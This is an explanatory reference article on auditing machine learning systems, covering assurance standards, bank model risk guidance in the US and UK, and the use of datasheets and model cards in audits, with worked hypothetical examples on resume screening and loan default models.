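# Auditing machine learning systems: documentation, validation and assurance evidence

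## What an audit of a machine learning system is

A machine learning audit is a systematic check of a model, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. It ends with a report on what the evidence supports. The practice is new, and most of its methods come from financial audit, bank supervision, information systems audit and safety engineering.

People ask for audits when they have to rely on something they cannot check. A job applicant rejected by software cannot inspect it, and often the employer that bought it cannot either. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, given to someone who has to rely on the claim but cannot check it.

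In a hypothetical example, a retail chain buys a resume-screening model from a software vendor. The model scores each resume from 0 to 100, and recruiters read only those that score above 70.

### The parties and the parts

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the accountants' international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. It requires at least three parties: the organisation responsible for what is being audited, the auditor, and a reader who will rely on the report. Here the responsible organisation is the chain (for its hiring) or the vendor (for the model), and the reader might be a regulator or the chain's board. The responsible organisation may be one of the readers but not the only one, so a consultant's private advice to the managers who run the screening is not assurance. The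 other reader can belong to the same organisation, as when a board asks for assurance about work that its own managers are responsible for.

The scope fixes what the audit covers, for instance one version of the model, used for store-assistant jobs, from January to June.

An auditor judges a system against criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allows these to come from law, a published standard or the organisation's own policies and plans. For IAASB, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results with them. "The model treats applicants fairly" is not reliable, since two auditors could measure quite different things. A reliable version is "The shares of men and women who score above 70 differ by no more than five percentage points", though a reader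 may still object that it is incomplete because it leaves out age and disability.

Audit evidence is anything the findings are based on, such as records, test results, interviews and observations. The IAASB offers rules of thumb for judging how reliable it is. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from outside the audited organisation, or if the auditor observed something directly rather than inferred it. Notes written at a meeting are also more reliable than later recollections of it. Each rule has exceptions; for example, an outside source may not know enough about the subject.

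A finding is the result of comparing evidence with a criterion. The conclusion is the auditor's overall judgement. It can be clean, qualified (meaning it holds except for a stated matter) or adverse, or the auditor can decline to give one. If the vendor refuses to let the auditor run test resumes through the model, and the auditor cannot get the necessary evidence another way, the IAASB's framework does not allow a clean conclusion.

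### Audit, evaluation and certification

Writers on AI often use "audit" for almost any test of a model. The neighbouring activities differ in what they produce.

| Activity | What happens in the resume-screening case | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | An engineer runs the model on 5,000 old resumes and counts how often it agrees with recruiters | A measurement |
| Validation | Staff who did not build the model judge whether it is sound enough for ranking store assistants | A judgement of fitness for that use |
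| Inspection | An examiner opens the installed system and compares its version, cut-off score and applicant notice with the contract | A statement of what conforms |
| Audit | An auditor gathers tests, records and interviews and sets them against criteria | A report with findings and a conclusion |
| Certification | An outside body decides that the product, or the vendor's way of managing it, meets a standard | A certificate |

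Most of these share the vocabulary of *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. Under its definition, the requirements for an audit are set before the audit starts, whereas an evaluation can be done without requirements. If the engineer reports 83% agreement with recruiters, that doesn't establish whether 83% is enough or whether agreeing with those recruiters was a good thing. The figure becomes audit evidence when someone checks how the engineer got it and compares it with a criterion.

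In the table, "validation" has the meaning US banks give it, which is a check of a model by people other than its developers before the bank relies on it. Machine learning engineers also use the word for tuning a model on data held back from training.

Inspection and audit overlap, and ISO/IEC allows either for a product. An inspector typically examines the state of the product, while an auditor is more likely to check the approvals and records behind it. An audit may lead to certification, but many do not. Accreditation is formal recognition that the auditing or certifying body is itself competent and impartial.

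### Who does the auditing

In an internal audit, the organisation checks itself. The chain might send staff from its audit department to examine the hiring team. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary page of the European Union Agency for Railways, gives an ISO definition that requires auditors not to be responsible for what they audit. An audit by a hired consultant is still internal if the consultant works on the chain's behalf and under its control, because ISO/IEC counts that work as the chain's own.

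When the chain audits its vendor, it conducts a second-party audit, also called a customer audit. A third-party audit is conducted by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. ISO/IEC lists regulators among the bodies that represent users, which makes them second parties, but ISO classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party.

Independence is freedom from interests or ties that could sway the findings. ISO/IEC uses "independence" more narrowly, for freedom from another body's control, and "impartiality" for objectivity about the outcome. The distinction is useful because an auditor can have one without the other. IAASB permits the audited organisation to hire its own auditor, and an audit firm that the organisation does not control may still hope to be hired again.

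### How much assurance, and about what

Financial auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor works until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low, and then gives a positive opinion that the chain complied, in all material respects, with its screening policy. "Material" means large enough to influence readers' decisions. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, sometimes little more than asking questions and analysing figures. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the chain broke its policy.

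A hurried reader could take the two sentences for the same news. They differ a good deal, since an auditor who has looked in few places will usually find little. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence persuades without proving. (A separate scale, AI Assurance Levels, exists for audits of frontier AI developers.)

Much of an auditor's work concerns controls, the measures an organisation takes to reduce a risk. Suppose the chain has a rule that before any update to the model goes live, an analyst compares the scores of men and women on recent applications and the head of recruitment signs the result. The rule can fail in two ways, and auditors test for each separately.

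*AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, sets out both tests. The test of design checks whether the control would work if competent people with the right authority carried it out as intended. If the chain never records applicants' sex, the analyst has nothing to compare, and the control fails this test. The test of operation checks whether people actually carry out the control as intended. If the vendor shipped eleven updates between January and June, the auditor would ask for eleven signed comparisons and might find nine dated before the relevant update's release and two dated after.

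PCAOB ranks the methods by how much evidence they ordinarily yield. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, reading the documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control works. A control does not have to work every time, so the auditor has to decide how much the two late signatures matter. An audit that covered only March might have missed them, so PCAOB gives more weight to tests that span a longer period.

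Good results on both tests would not show whether the model's scores are useful. An organisation can follow a sensible approval procedure exactly and still approve a poor model, which is one reason machine learning audits tend to need tests of the model as well as of the controls around it.

### Why a model is harder to audit than accounts

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that nobody chose by hand. To make the resume screener, the vendor's engineers might collect past resumes, each labelled with whether a recruiter invited the applicant. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the numbers until the model's scores match the old decisions as closely as possible. The resulting model can favour applicants with retail experience without any line of code containing that rule, because the preference is spread across the numbers. If the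 old recruiters favoured men, the model may well favour them too.

An auditor can rarely establish whether a single score is right in the way an accountant can check an entry by tracing a payment to an invoice. One good applicant with a score of 40 does not show that the model is faulty, because every such model makes some mistakes, so the criteria have to concern rates. Rates estimated from a sample are subject to sampling error. Suppose the auditor tests 100 men and 100 women, and 30 of the men and 24 of the women score above 70. The gap is six points, which is over the five-point limit, but its standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.24 × 0.76/100), or about 6.3 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and the same rates, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. Chance no longer plausibly explains the gap, but the usual 95% interval runs from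 roughly 4.8 to 7.2 points, so the auditor still cannot tell whether the model exceeds the limit.

The result also depends on whose resumes the auditor used. If the chain starts recruiting warehouse workers, or applicants begin to write their resumes with a chatbot, the rates may shift even if the model stays the same. Updates to the model can also change scores in ways its makers did not intend. Under the IAASB's framework, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period that the auditor examined. This limit matters more for a model that the vendor retrains every month than for a payroll process, because the audit report may describe a version of the model that is no longer in use.

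An audit can also depend on what the vendor shares, because most organisations buy AI rather than build it, as the British trade association techUK observes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*. The chain is responsible for its hiring but may have neither the training data nor the model's internal numbers to give an auditor. Mökander and Floridi studied an ethics audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied models and training data, and found that relying on these partners limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

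### How settled the field is

The AstraZeneca case is one of 58 documents in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026), a scoping review, which maps what a literature contains without trying to pool its results. The review covers audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it. In the retail case, the program that extracts text from uploaded resumes might drop every second page. Applicants would then get the wrong scores even if the model passed all its own tests.

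In November 2024 the reviewers searched six databases for documents in which terms for AI appeared near terms for auditing. Adding 77 documents from their own collection brought the total to 4,259. They removed duplicates and retracted papers, then screened the rest by vote. They kept documents that proposed, conducted, assisted or reviewed an audit of an AI system and also dealt with connections beyond the model. They deliberately imposed no definition of "audit".

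The 58 remaining documents have little in common. Davis and colleagues counted more than 28 approaches, including frameworks, scorecards, simulations and software plug-ins, which set out to assess 33 qualities. Technical performance was the most common, in 69.0% of the documents, followed by transparency in 56.9%. The average document addressed seven qualities, and one addressed 18. About two thirds (65.5%) put forward a concept or proposal rather than applying an existing method. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Although an audit is supposed to end with a report, only 19.0% produced an audit summary or report.

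More than half of the documents named no explicit auditor role. Where the word "auditor" appeared, it could mean an employee, an outside body or a "collaborative" outsider working alongside the company, and most documents did not indicate what qualifications the auditor should have. Nearly three quarters took an internal approach. Davis and colleagues connect this with access, since the developers and managers are the people who can get at the data and the model. The drawback is that the auditors are then largely the people being audited.

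Davis and colleagues compare the 58 documents with audits in aviation, which need an independent outside auditor, a traceable procedure under a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system for faults that arise at that level. The documents meet the last condition, but only because the reviewers selected for it. Most fall short on the other two, and the reviewers conclude that they look more like evaluations than audits.

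That verdict is fair for this corpus but probably too harsh for the field. Academic databases naturally contain many proposals, and the reviewers warn that their search may under-represent work in industry. They also left out ISO and IEEE standards, and their search stopped two years ago. Such a sample includes little of what commercial auditors do for clients. But sampling doesn't easily explain the missing auditor, because even a proposal can specify who should do the audit.

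In its September 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology identified quality, skills and access to information among the obstacles for firms that sell AI assurance. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the department judged the market too young for general certification requirements for those firms. The government chose instead to convene a consortium, whose planned work includes a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. In accounting, by contrast, an auditor who claims to follow the IAASB's standard must already be subject to a code of ethics and belong to a firm with a system of quality control, or meet rules at least as demanding.

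## US banks: listing and validating models

A large US bank may run hundreds of statistical models to help it decide who gets a loan, what its investments are worth and how much money to set aside for losses. From 2011 until April 2026, federal supervisors expected banks to keep a list of these models and to have people other than the developers check them. The supervisors then replaced their guidance with a shorter and looser text.

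The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it. The OCC had issued guidance on validation in 2000, and both agencies accepted that many banks already did much of what they were now asking for. The 2011 guidance mainly broadened the scope to cover the whole life of a model, including who approves it, who may use it and where the bank records it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The law firm Orrick writes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the guidance led to substantial spending on regular validation, documentation and organisational structures. By 2026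 the agencies described model inventories as common industry practice.

### What goes on the list

The 2011 guidance defined a model as any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. The inputs could be judgements, as long as the output was a number. The definition covered much more than machine learning. A spreadsheet that projects deposits from interest rates could qualify, and the agencies singled out spreadsheets that users build themselves as particularly prone to model risk.

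Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant for a used-car loan will default within twelve months. Under the 2011 guidance, the model's inventory entry would give its purpose (approving and pricing used-car loans), any restrictions on its use, the source of its inputs and the destination of its outputs. It would name the people responsible for developing and validating the model. It would also give the date of the last update, the dates of past and planned validations, any exceptions to the bank's policy, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. A variant for motorcycle loans that needed its own validation would get a separate, cross-referenced entry. The inventory would also include models still in development and those recently retired.

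The inventory helps a bank see what its models have in common. If one credit bureau file feeds the used-car model, the credit card model and the model that sets loss reserves, an error in the file will distort all three. A bank's inventory is an internal record, unlike the public registers some governments keep of their algorithms.

Because no bank can examine every model with equal care, the agencies tied the level of scrutiny to materiality, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the model and how badly a failure would hurt the bank. Complexity, uncertain inputs and wide use also raise the risk. The agencies let banks decide how to rank models by these factors, and banks commonly sort them into a few tiers. The used-car model might go in the top tier because it approves loans that no employee reviews, while a model that forecasts call-centre traffic might go in the bottom one.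 The tier determines how thoroughly and how often the bank validates a model.

### Who challenges the model

The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. The agencies said this depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Validators should be independent so that their incentives don't bias the review. They should not have built the model, and generally should not use it or have a stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the validation work, since they know the model best, but an independent person then had to review that work critically. The agencies were wary of relying on complaints from users. The head of car lending, for example, will object quickly if the model turns away too many customers, but may never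 object if it approves too many and sales and bonuses rise.

Validators' influence is harder to judge from an organisation chart, so the agencies suggested looking for cases in which a bank had changed a model, or how it used one, because of a validation. If a validator found significant deficiencies, the bank was to prohibit the model's use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them.

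Internal auditors check whether validations happen on time, whether validators have the skill and standing to object, and whether the model inventory is accurate and complete. A good way to test completeness is to trace a sample of loan decisions back to whatever calculated them, because reading the inventory won't reveal a model that is missing from it. Anyone who has validated models must not take part in assessing the overall framework.

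Government examiners can ask to see all of this, but their reports are confidential. The public can read the criteria but seldom the findings, so it is hard to say how well the system has worked.

### The three parts of a validation

A validator first assesses conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design suits its use. The evidence is mostly the developers' documentation, which is much fuller than a model card, the short summary that some AI developers publish. If the developers built the used-car model on loans from 2021 and 2022, the validator would ask whether those borrowers resemble today's applicants. The validator would also ask why the developers chose these variables and what a different method would have predicted, and would run sensitivity tests. Raising an applicant's income by 1% should change the estimated risk only a little, and a large change suggests that the model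 is unstable.

Theory is of limited help in validating a machine learning model. In their 2026 text, the agencies acknowledged that for some models it may be more practical to measure interpretability or compare results with those of other models.

Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. One part of it, process verification, checks that the data arrive complete, that the computer code is correct and that the bank logs every change. JPMorgan Chase found problems of this kind in a new risk model after traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. Internal reviewers had approved the model that January, but the bank's own task force found that it ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the positions look less risky than they were. A review of the model's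 theory alone would not have caught this error, though the error did not cause the losses by itself.

Monitoring also covers overrides. If loan officers often approve applicants whom the model would reject, and those borrowers repay well, the officers probably have information that the model lacks. Validators also benchmark the model, comparing its output with an alternative such as a credit bureau's score. The agencies warned against taking too much comfort from agreement between the two.

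Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Its main form is back-testing, which makes this comparison on a period that the developers did not use to build the model, over a time window that matches the forecast. For a twelve-month default model, the bank has to wait twelve months for the results, so the agencies asked for early-warning measures in the meantime. They also asked for several tests, since each has weaknesses.

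### Validating a default model

In a hypothetical example, the used-car bank made 5,000 loans in the first quarter of 2025 and has followed each for twelve months. The model put the borrowers into four bands.

| Band | Predicted default rate | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safest) | 1% | 500 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 26 |
| C | 3% | 1,500 | 45 | 58 |
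| D (riskiest) | 6.5% | 2,000 | 130 | 169 |
| All | 4% | 5,000 | 200 | 260 |

The validator first checks the ranking. The actual default rate rises from 1.4% in band A to about 8.5% in band D, so the order is right. A common summary of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted was in a riskier band than a randomly chosen borrower who did not, with ties counted as half. A random ranking would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Here the AUC is about 0.65, almost exactly what it would have been if every prediction in the table had been correct, so the model ranks borrowers about as well as expected.

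A model can rank borrowers well and still get their probabilities of default wrong. Dividing every prediction by ten, for example, would leave the borrowers in the same order and the AUC unchanged. To check the level of the predictions, the validator uses a calibration test, which compares the number of predicted defaults with the actual number. The model predicted 200 defaults, but 260 loans defaulted. If the 5,000 loans default independently, each with a 4% probability, the standard error is √(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 13.9. The excess of 60 is then about 4.3 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

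How much this matters depends on how the bank uses the model. A sound ranking is enough if the bank only wants to turn away the riskiest fifth of applicants. But if it also uses the probabilities to set interest rates and reserves, it will set them too low. At a loss of $8,000 per default, the bank planned for $1.6 million in losses and lost almost $2.1 million.

The figure of 4.3 standard errors is too high because borrowers do not default independently. When a large employer closes or petrol prices jump, many of them get into trouble together. If the correlation between any two loans is ρ, the variance of the total number of defaults grows by a factor of 1 + 4,999ρ. A correlation of just 0.001 raises the standard error to about 34 and shrinks the excess to 1.8 standard errors, and a correlation of 0.01 shrinks it to 0.6. With one year of data, the validator can be confident that the predictions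 were too low for these loans, but can't tell whether the model is faulty or the year was unusually bad.

More evidence would help to separate the two explanations. If default rates on used-car loans rose by a similar amount at other banks, the economy is the more likely explanation. Results from other years would also help, as would checking each band separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Even a total of exactly 200 defaults would not have shown that the model was accurate if band A had produced 40 of them and band D 95.

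The table also leaves out the applicants the bank rejected. Nobody knows whether they would have repaid, so these figures cannot show whether the model turned away good borrowers.

### When the borrowers change

Defaults take a year to arrive, but the bank has the scores on the day people apply. Many lenders therefore watch for shifts in the scores with the population stability index (PSI). For each score band, the analyst takes the share of borrowers now (a) and the share expected from the data used to build the model (e), and adds up the results:

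PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose a quarter of the borrowers in the development data fell into each band. In the 2025 loans, the shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The four terms are 0.137, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.071, which sum to about 0.23, compared with zero if the shares were identical.

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher is a major shift. These thresholds are conventions, and neither the 2011 guidance nor its replacement mentions the index. Some analysts set the upper threshold at 0.20, which would make this bank's result a major shift. The value also depends on how the analyst defines the bands. If the analyst merged A with B and C with D, the same borrowers would give 0.17.

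The rule of thumb is the same for small and large samples, even though sample size affects the index. With ten bands and 100 borrowers, the index will exceed 0.10 roughly a third of the time even if nothing has changed, but with 5,000 borrowers this practically never happens.

The index measures only how far the mix has moved. It would have the same value here if the shares had gone to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, with safer borrowers replacing riskier ones. A high value does not show that the predictions are wrong. In the example, the model handled the new mix as it should, since its average prediction rose from 3.1% in the development data to 4%. The extra defaults arose within the bands, with B, C and D each having about 30% more than predicted (band A has too few to judge). A low value does not guarantee accurate predictions either, because the same kinds of applicant can start to default more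 often.

A reasonable validation report would approve the model for ranking applicants and restrict its use in pricing until the bank had raised the probabilities or found the cause. The 2011 guidance required any such adjustment to have its own independent review, and required the bank to compare the adjusted model with the original on actual outcomes to check that the adjustment was an improvement.

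### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, described the change and also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
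|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that uses theory to produce estimates | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules are excluded |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Inventory | Banks should keep a firm-wide list, with suggested contents | Common practice; should hold enough to understand the risks |
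| Timing of checks | Validation before use; review at least once a year | Validation generally before use; no fixed interval afterwards |
| Independence | Validators generally neither build nor use the model | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Vendor models | Banks should require evidence and test results from the vendor | Banks should understand and validate the model, though they may not get its code or data |
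| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies kept the main method, including effective challenge and all three parts of validation, but described it in much less detail. They also kept the idea of ranking models and explained it more clearly. A model's materiality now depends on its exposure (for instance, the size of the loan portfolio it affects) and its purpose. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model and watch whether it becomes more important.

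Orrick reads the new text as giving less weight to independence, because the agencies wrote that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on the structure of the organisation. The emphasis has changed more than the principle. In 2011 the agencies already wrote that independence was "not an end in itself" and that they would judge it by actions and outcomes. But they also described what would support it, such as separate reporting lines and suitable pay, and the new text omits those details.

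For vendor models, the bank must still find out how the product works and compare its results with actual outcomes. The agencies dropped the advice to plan for a vendor going out of business or ending support for its model.

A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still find the guidance relevant if it has many complex models or activities unusual for a community bank. Orrick gives $1 billion as the earlier threshold, but that figure came from the FDIC's 2017 adoption of the 2011 guidance, which set no threshold itself.

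The 2026 guidance also narrows the definition of model risk to "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 definition included financial loss, poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. Neither version was written to protect rejected loan applicants, who have to rely on laws such as those against discrimination in lending.

The sentence in the guidance that drew most attention says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This changes less than it seems to, because the agencies had already adopted a general rule to this effect for all their guidance in 2021. A footnote cites that rule and preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words the provision slightly differently, saying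 that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. If the used-car bank never validated its model, an examiner could no longer simply point to the missing report and would have to argue that the failure to validate endangered the bank.

### Whether the looser regime is wise

Supporters of the change argue that banks and examiners had come to apply the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. This argument has some merit. The annual review in the 2011 guidance could simply confirm earlier work, but in 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that they did not need to validate their models every year. If a small bank's only analyst spends the spring re-validating a deposit forecast, the analyst has less time for the model that approves loans. *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (Randall, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the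 Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has since called for lighter requirements for smaller institutions.

In a comment to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association, an industry group, called the old guidance an effective foundation even for AI. It asked the agencies to clarify the guidance so that banks could adopt AI more easily (CBA, 2025).

One argument against the change is that it gives validators less leverage. A validator who wants to delay a profitable model has to persuade people with more power, and the threat of an examiner criticising the bank for ignoring the guidance, which is now weaker, probably used to help. In October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap a wider set of recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight that growing AI risks require,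 according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Banks' practices may change less than the text of the guidance. Lawyers writing in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor expect the guidance to shape what examiners look for in model inventories and validations, even though it is not binding. Large banks have also already paid for their validation teams. No public figures yet show whether banks are validating fewer models or validating them less thoroughly, and such figures may never appear because bank examinations are confidential.

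The argument for loosening seems strong for simple models at small banks. It is much weaker for generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The agencies excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a fair reason to leave out detailed instructions, which would soon be out of date, but not to leave out the general principles, because new and changing systems most need independent review. The guidance still covers other AI, so it would apply to the used-car model even if that model used machine learning.

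### Filling the gap for generative and agentic AI

The agencies told banks to rely on their own risk management for anything the guidance excluded, and Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, made the same point to bankers in June. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

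In April the agencies also promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It does not appear to have come out by early December. Five federal agencies had already asked the public broad questions about banks' use of AI in 2021, before generative AI was widely used (CFPB, *Agencies seek wide range of views*).

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. That month, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had some suitable tools.

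On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses this term for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework's sixteen components include permitted use, human oversight, testing and internal audit. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is designed to do, which data and systems it may access and when a person has to step in. The inventory can then link these limits to the system's owner and monitoring arrangements. Some model risk management principles may still be useful, but the bank can adapt how often and how independently it validates.

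The OCC ranks the risk of these systems by their possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much the bank lets the system do by itself, and gives less weight to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This fits poorly with the April guidance, which covers only complex methods and excludes fixed rules. The November approach looks better suited to agents, because the damage they can do depends on what they have permission to do.

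However, the framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Examiners can use it to decide what to ask, but a bank that answers poorly has not broken a standard.

### The Bank of England's version

The British counterpart is closer to the 2011 guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, published its model risk principles in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The principles apply to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so they don't cover many small lenders.

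For those firms, SS1/23 has a wider scope than either US text. It covers models whose output is qualitative as well as numerical, and it does not exclude AI. Firms are expected to keep a full inventory, rank models by materiality and complexity, and have them validated independently. They are also expected to make a named senior manager personally accountable for how the firm manages model risk, an expectation that neither US text contains.

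## Model cards and Google's internal audit procedure

A bank's validator works largely from documents written by the model's developers. Outside banking, developers had no standard form for such documents until 2018 and 2019, when researchers, several of them at Google, proposed the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, which describes a trained model. In 2020, a group that included some of the same researchers explained how a company's own auditors could use both to examine a product before release.

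### Datasheets for datasets

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions for a dataset's creators fall into seven categories: motivation (why they made the dataset and who paid for it), composition (what each record contains, and which groups of people appear in what proportions), collection (where the records came from and whether the people in them consented), preprocessing and labelling, uses (including tasks for which nobody should use the data), distribution, and maintenance.

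*Datasheets for Datasets* describes about a year of revising its questions and trying them out with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when they were grouped together, so the final version spreads them across the other groups. It also replaces direct questions about regulatory compliance with questions about the relevant facts, on the advice of outside lawyers. This probably helps an auditor, who can check the consent wording given in a datasheet against the consent form but can do little with a "yes" about compliance.

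Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the answers to a datasheet's questions because they wanted dataset creators to use the questions to reconsider choices they could still change. They did not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains. More recently, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommended that organisations admit a training dataset to their registries only if it has a datasheet.

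### A model card, filled in

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) designed the model card as a companion to the datasheet. It has nine sections and is one or two pages long. They put most weight on the test results, which developers should report separately for each relevant group of people and for combinations of groups. One of their examples is a smile detector with two problems that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. It missed more smiles among men than among women, and when it did report a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for any other group.

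Suppose the vendor of the retail chain's resume-screening model publishes this card. The model "misses" a suitable applicant whose score does not clear the chain's cut-off of 70.

| Section | The vendor's entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 4.2, March 2026; decision-tree model; support address | Compare the version with the one the chain has installed |
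| Intended use | Ranking applicants for store-assistant jobs; not for management jobs | Compare it with how the chain uses the model |
| Factors | Sex and age; not disability, which applicants do not record | Confirm what data exist and judge the choice |
| Metrics | Share of suitable applicants missed | Recalculate it and judge whether it is the right measure |
| Evaluation data | 4,000 resumes of applicants whom recruiters found suitable, half of them women | Inspect a sample, if the vendor allows it |
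| Training data | "A large and diverse set of past resumes" (confidential) | Nothing without access |
| Quantitative analyses | Missed: 10% of men, 11% of women, 22% of women aged 50 or over | Run the test again |
| Ethical considerations | "We take fairness seriously"; names do not affect scores | Nothing with the first claim; test the second by changing the names on resumes |
| Caveats and recommendations | Not tested on resumes written with a chatbot | Run that test |

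The gap between men and women is only one point, but it can hide a larger gap between age groups. If 100 of the 2,000 women were 50 or over, the model missed 22 of them (22%) and 198 of the other 1,900 (about 10%). With only 100 older women, the 95% interval for their miss rate is roughly 14% to 30%. The vendor should have printed that interval, since Mitchell and colleagues ask for one wherever possible.

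Rerunning the test can show the auditor that the vendor calculated correctly, but not that the test was fair. If some of the 4,000 resumes were also in the training data, the model was trained on those answers. The auditor can't rule this out while the training data stay confidential, so the unsupported claim about the training data in one row weakens the test evidence in another.

An auditor can treat the intended-use entry as an audit criterion, even though nobody can test what the vendor intended. If the entry doesn't cover choosing store managers and the chain uses the model for that, it is a finding against the chain, however well the model performs.

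Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and suggested third-party audits as one of several complements. Their other example was a card for Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The card listed the tool's training data as proprietary. The tool's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did much better, so a card that describes the wrong version can badly mislead readers.

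### Auditing a product before release

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) made these documents part of a five-stage internal audit. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, but the paper demonstrated the procedure on an invented consultancy, Company X, and reported no audit of a Google product. The audit criteria are Company X's five principles: transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and another wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

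| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | Product requirements, statement of principles, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built which part and how it could fail | Map of the people involved, map of the system, interview findings, first failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the existing documentation and look for gaps | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
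| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan a response | Updated failure analysis, remediation plan, design history file, summary report |

During scoping, the auditors do little work on the system itself. They ask who could be affected, and they are supposed to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups in the review. In the photo booth case, the worst outcome they foresee is annoying or excluding some customers. In the child abuse case, an error could leave a child in danger or separate a family that might have recovered.

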